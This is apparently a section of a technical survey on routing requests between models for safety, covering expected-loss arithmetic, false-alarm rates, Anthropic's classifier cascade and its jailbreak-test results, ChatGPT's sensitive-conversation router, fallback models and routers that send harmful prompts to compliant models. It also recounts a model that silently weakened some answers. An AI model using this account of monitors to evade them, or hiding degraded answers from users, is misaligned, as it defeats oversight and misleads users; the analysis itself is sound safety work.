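| Speculative cascade with Diff | Aligned drafter, base verifier | None if an aligned drafter exists | Distributions from both | One large run per draft |
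| Proxy tuning, emulated fine-tuning | Base model, small model before and after tuning | Small model only | Distributions from all three | One large and two small runs per token |
| Reward-shifted sampling | Same three models | Small model only | Distributions from all three | 1.4 to 1.6 times the large model's time |
| Safety-aware decoding | Large chat model, small safety-trained model | Small model only | Distributions from both | 0.71 to 0.92 times the large model's time per token |
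| Reward-guided decoding | Drafter, large model, reward model | Reward model, if none is available | None from the two writing models | Up to 4.4 times less computation than the large model |
| Opening by the small model | Aligned drafter, base model | Optional training of the drafter | Base model's probability for each drafted token | 0.84 to 1.03 times the base model's time per token |
| Co-LLM | Fine-tuned small model, large model | Small model, with the large one running | Large model's probability for the correct token, during training | One small run per token, plus a large run at each handover |
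| Nudging | Base model, small aligned model | None if an aligned guide exists | Base model's highest probability | One large run per token, plus calls to the guide |

The overhead figures come from different experiments and hardware, so small differences between rows mean little. An operator who has only a base model and an off-the-shelf aligned model from another family could use Nudging or let the aligned model write the opening. An operator with matched small models and full access to their probabilities could use proxy tuning, which can also correct a base model that assigns high probability to the wrong opening.

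## Handing a whole request to a safer model

A deferral rule can be based on the risk of harm instead of uncertainty. A check that uses little compute estimates this risk from each request, or from the reply as the model writes it. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system hands the whole exchange either to a check that uses more compute and decides whether to block it, or to another model that answers instead. AI companies now run such systems in public products. The evidence on these systems covers safety but not instruction-following.

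### Harm as the loss

The expected-loss rule works the same way whether the loss measures wrong answers or harm. Let r be the chance that the default model's answer leads to harm, L the size of that harm, e the share of it that a handover would prevent, and k the cost of the handover, including any drop in the quality of the answer. Handing over is worthwhile when

r > k / (e × L).

Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, give an identity in which the change in the overall rate of harmful answers equals the share of requests handed over, multiplied by the second model's harm rate on those requests minus the default model's. If a system hands over 5% of requests, and on these the default model would answer harmfully 20% of the time and the second model 4%, the overall rate falls by 0.05 × 0.16, or 0.8 percentage points. The rate rises if the second model answers those requests harmfully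 more often than the default model would.

The default model's confidence is a poor estimate of how much harm a handover would prevent. It may be low for an obscure date, where a mistake does little damage, and high for the first word of a dangerous answer. A confidence threshold would work only if the replies with the lowest confidence were the ones where a handover prevented the most harm.

Confidence gives no information about L either. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, recommends routing partly on how severe a failure would be. It also recommends allowing escalation after generation, because a cheap option that looks adequate at first can turn out not to be.

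### Why most alarms are false

Dangerous requests are rare, so even an accurate check raises mostly false alarms. In a hypothetical case where one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and a check flags 95% of dangerous requests and 5% of harmless ones, about 98% of the flagged requests are harmless.

| | Requests | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 1,000 | 950 |
| Harmless | 999,000 | 49,950 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 50,900 |

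About 98% of the handovers are unnecessary. Cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to 0.5% would reduce the number of unnecessary handovers to 4,995, but they would still make up 84% of all handovers.

Handing over harmless requests can be acceptable if the safer model's answers are only slightly worse. Suppose a harmful answer does 1,000 units of harm, and the safer model prevents 90% of that harm but gives answers that are worse by 1 unit. Handing over a request is then worthwhile if r, the chance that it is dangerous, exceeds 1/900, or 0.11%. A flagged request has a 1.87% chance of being dangerous, so it is well worth handing over. Refusing would prevent all the harm, but if leaving the user without an answer loses 20 units, the threshold rises to 2%, and refusing every flagged request would lose slightly more than it saved.

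A second check can sort the requests that the first check flags. If it catches 95% of the dangerous requests it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, the system blocks about 900 dangerous requests and 500 harmless ones. Because the system blocks a request only if both checks flag it, it misses about 98 dangerous requests, roughly twice as many as the first check alone.

### Anthropic's two-stage classifiers

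Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are models that detect and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what is allowed. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version reduced the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised compute costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

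In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set out to reduce both drawbacks. They first replaced the separate checks on prompts and replies with one classifier that reads each reply together with its prompt. This improved protection but used 50% more compute. They then added a smaller classifier that used about a third as much compute as the larger one. It read every exchange and passed about 10% of them to the larger classifier. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses an average of 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, so further savings had to come mainly from reducing the compute it used.

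The final version starts with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the internal values that the guarded model already produces as it writes. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, such a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the final score is a weighted average of the two, with 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. Most cascades discard the first model's output at this point, but keeping it helps here because the probe and the classifier share fewer errors than two ordinary classifiers do.

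The table compares the four designs. A high-risk vulnerability is a method that obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions.

| Design | Compute, relative to the older design | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
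| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues measured the final system on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% for refusal, so about 99% of escalations ended without a refusal. An operator can tolerate this because an escalation uses some compute but does not itself block the answer.

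Anthropic puts the added compute at about 1% and describes the refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. In the researchers' comparison, however, the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic, and the cascade without a probe refused less than the final system. The clearest gain is therefore in compute. The evidence that the final system protects better than the earlier cascade is weaker. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the final system and five in 569,000 on the earlier one, which is equivalent to about 1.7 in 198,000.

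The first stage can look for something other than jailbreaks. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI has used a fast topic filter to decide when to run a classifier that needs more compute. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026) describes another system, SafeRoute, which applies difficulty-based deferral to the safety check itself by calling a large safety classifier only for inputs that are hard for a small one.

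### Sensitive conversations in ChatGPT

A risk check can also determine which model answers. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model like GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI chose reasoning models because, in its tests, they followed safety guidelines more consistently and were more resistant to adversarial prompts.

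By the end of the month, OpenAI was testing the system and users were objecting. The Decoder reported that emotional or personal prompts could switch a user to a stricter model without notice. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded that the switch was temporary and applied message by message, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked (quoted in Willison, 2025). A user who did not ask could still mistake the stricter model's reply for one from the model they had chosen.

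On 11 December 2025, OpenAI ended automatic switching to reasoning models for users on its free and low-cost Go plans, according to a release note quoted in Gizmodo. The Decoder reported that this also ended the handover of conversations that showed signs of distress, although Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router. Cost may have been one reason, since the router had raised the share of free users who used reasoning models from under 1% to 7%.

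OpenAI said the default model, GPT-5.2 Instant, had improved enough to handle these conversations itself (Storyboard18, 2025). If so, the expected-loss rule would support the change, because a handover adds no safety once the default model is as safe as the second. But the September announcement included no scores for either model on such conversations and no error rate for the distress detector, so outsiders had little basis for judging how much protection the handover had provided.

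### Falling back to a less capable model

Anthropic's 2026 models pass some flagged requests to a less capable model to limit how much help a user can get with a dangerous request. Anthropic describes these handovers in two help pages, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

| Model the user chose | Cybersecurity | Biology | Developing frontier language models |
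|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | An Opus model |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No handover | No handover |

The checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a document can trigger a handover even if the user's question does not. The apps show a notice and label the reply with the name of the model that wrote it. Users can turn switching off, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation. Some requests never go to a second model. For example, the Opus models block attempts to extract their internal reasoning.

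Developers who use Anthropic's API must opt in to the handover, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. A benchmark score for one of these models may therefore depend on whether the tester opted in, and may include answers from the fallback model. The handover can also happen partway through a reply. If the reply is streaming, the fallback model continues from the text already written; otherwise, it starts again.

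A false alarm can affect more than one answer. In the apps, the conversation stays on the fallback model until the user switches back. In the API, server-side fallback usually sends later turns straight to the fallback model for about an hour, which avoids paying for attempts that the first model's classifiers would probably block again.

Anthropic calls Fable's safeguards "intentionally broad". It tells users to expect high fallback rates on cybersecurity work and does not recommend Fable for professional biology research. Verified organisations can apply for less restricted versions of the Opus models. OpenAI has a similar arrangement for GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "High" rating for cybersecurity capability. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, monitors send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cyber tasks. OpenAI acknowledges that this can affect legitimate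 work, and lets users regain access by verifying their identity.

Anthropic originally made an exception for questions about frontier AI development, which Fable 5 would answer in a deliberately weakened form without telling the user. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a backlash against the passage in the model's safety documentation that revealed this. Willison reported that Anthropic apologised and replaced the hidden weakening with a visible handover to Opus 4.8. A hidden downgrade makes false alarms harder to correct, because users who cannot tell a weakened answer from the model's best attempt have no reason to report a mistake.

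### When saving money makes answers less safe

A router chooses a model before any model has answered. A router that chooses only on cost and quality may send harmful requests to a cheap model that seldom refuses them. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2025) tested for this by giving harmful prompts from the AdvBench collection to three open-source routers. The routers had been trained on people's preferences between models' answers, and they chose between GPT-4o and the much smaller Mistral-7B.

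The routers sent 4%, 8% and 48% of the harmful prompts to GPT-4o. They also sent it 92% to 100% of a set of very simple programming questions, although the small model, Mistral, could have answered those equally well. Mistral complied with every harmful request, while GPT-4o refused all those written in plain language. A system using the router that sent 4% would therefore have complied with nearly all the plain requests that GPT-4o alone would have refused.

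Kassem and colleagues conclude that the routers relied more on a question's category than on its difficulty. Even an accurate estimate of difficulty would not have solved the safety problem, because a harmful request can be easy to answer. Two commercial routers, which chose between models from a single developer, sent 69.3% and 10% of the harmful prompts to the stronger model. The test used only 50 underlying requests, and newer small models may refuse more often than Mistral-7B did.

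A larger study, *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, October 2026), suggests that other models have the same problem. It tested 12 open-weight models on 38,869 queries. About half were ordinary tasks, and the rest were security queries, which covered harmful requests, malicious instructions, privacy, bias and ethical judgements. The model that ranked first on security came ninth on ordinary tasks, and the one that ranked fourth on ordinary tasks came ninth on security.

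The best limit on reply length also differed between ordinary tasks and security tests. One coding model's score on ordinary tasks rose from 10.4% to 79.4% as the limit increased to about 4,000 tokens, but its security score was highest at 120 tokens, because a safe reply to a harmful request is often a short refusal.

The researchers built a router, SCRouter, that predicts the two qualities separately. A small classifier estimates the probability w that a query is a security query, and the router scores each option as

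(1 − w) × predicted usefulness + w × predicted security,

before subtracting a penalty for cost. Suppose model A has predicted scores of 0.8 for usefulness and 0.4 for security, and model B has 0.6 and 0.9. At w = 0.05, A leads by 0.78 to 0.62. At w = 0.9, B leads by 0.87 to 0.44.

The table shows the percentage of the gap between random and perfect choices that each router closed, averaged over a range of costs. A negative figure means the router did worse than random. The unseen queries came from sources outside the training data.

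| Router | Ordinary queries | Security queries | Ordinary, unseen | Security, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2-Router | 49.4 | 39.1 | 32.5 | 0.3 |
| RADAR (linear) | 44.9 | 27.4 | 38.3 | 19.9 |
| CARROT-KNN | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.1 | 1.2 |
| NIRT | 32.8 | 17.1 | 26.9 | −14.3 |
| SCRouter-L | 52.9 | 72.0 | 49.6 | 47.3 |

On unseen security queries, four of the seven existing routers tested did worse than random. SCRouter's performance also fell sharply, largely because its classifier identified 99.6% of familiar security queries but only 74.2% of unseen ones. It also misclassified 13.3% of unseen ordinary queries as security queries. These false positives have a limited effect in a benchmark where about half the queries concern security. If only one request in 1,000 were dangerous, more than 99% of the flagged requests would be harmless.

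### How much a safety router can add

A safety router also has to do better than the simplest alternative, sending every request to the safest model. Bhatti and Vaddina tested this on 393 harmful requests, using models from a pool of 44. They held out whole categories of request for testing because a router will receive requests unlike those in its training data.

With two models to choose from, the one that did best on the training data gave harmful answers to 23.0% of the test requests, and the router reduced this by 0.7 percentage points on average. With all 44 models, that rate was 11.3%, and the router reduced it by 3.1 points. The router usually made no difference, because in 82% to 91% of the tests it chose the model that did best on the training data for every request.

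The least harmful model in the pool refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate, so using a router instead of always choosing that model might make the system more useful, even if it reduced harm very little. Bhatti and Vaddina also tested AI agents that use software tools. Even a perfect router that chose the model before the task started could have reduced harm by at most 2 points, because the harmful instructions in these tests arrived later, in material the agent read while working. This is a reason to prefer checks that continue during generation, like Anthropic's.

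### What changes with a base model

The deployed systems hand requests from one aligned model to another, or to a classifier that guards an aligned model. The default model already follows instructions and refuses many harmful requests, so the risk check is needed only for a small share of traffic. An untuned base model also needs help with ordinary requests, which a risk check would not flag. For example, a risk check would not have stopped Llama-2-70b from miscounting the slices of apple, because the question is harmless.

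A needless handover would also weaken the answer more if the safer model were much smaller. When Fable 5 hands a harmless question to Opus 4.8, the user still gets an answer from a highly capable model. If a 70-billion-parameter base model handed the question to a 7-billion-parameter guide, the user would lose the larger model's knowledge for the whole reply, whereas Nudging uses the guide for only about one word in ten. But a check on the request does not depend on the base model's probabilities, so it could flag a harmful request even if the base model gave the first word of a dangerous answer a probability of 0.90.
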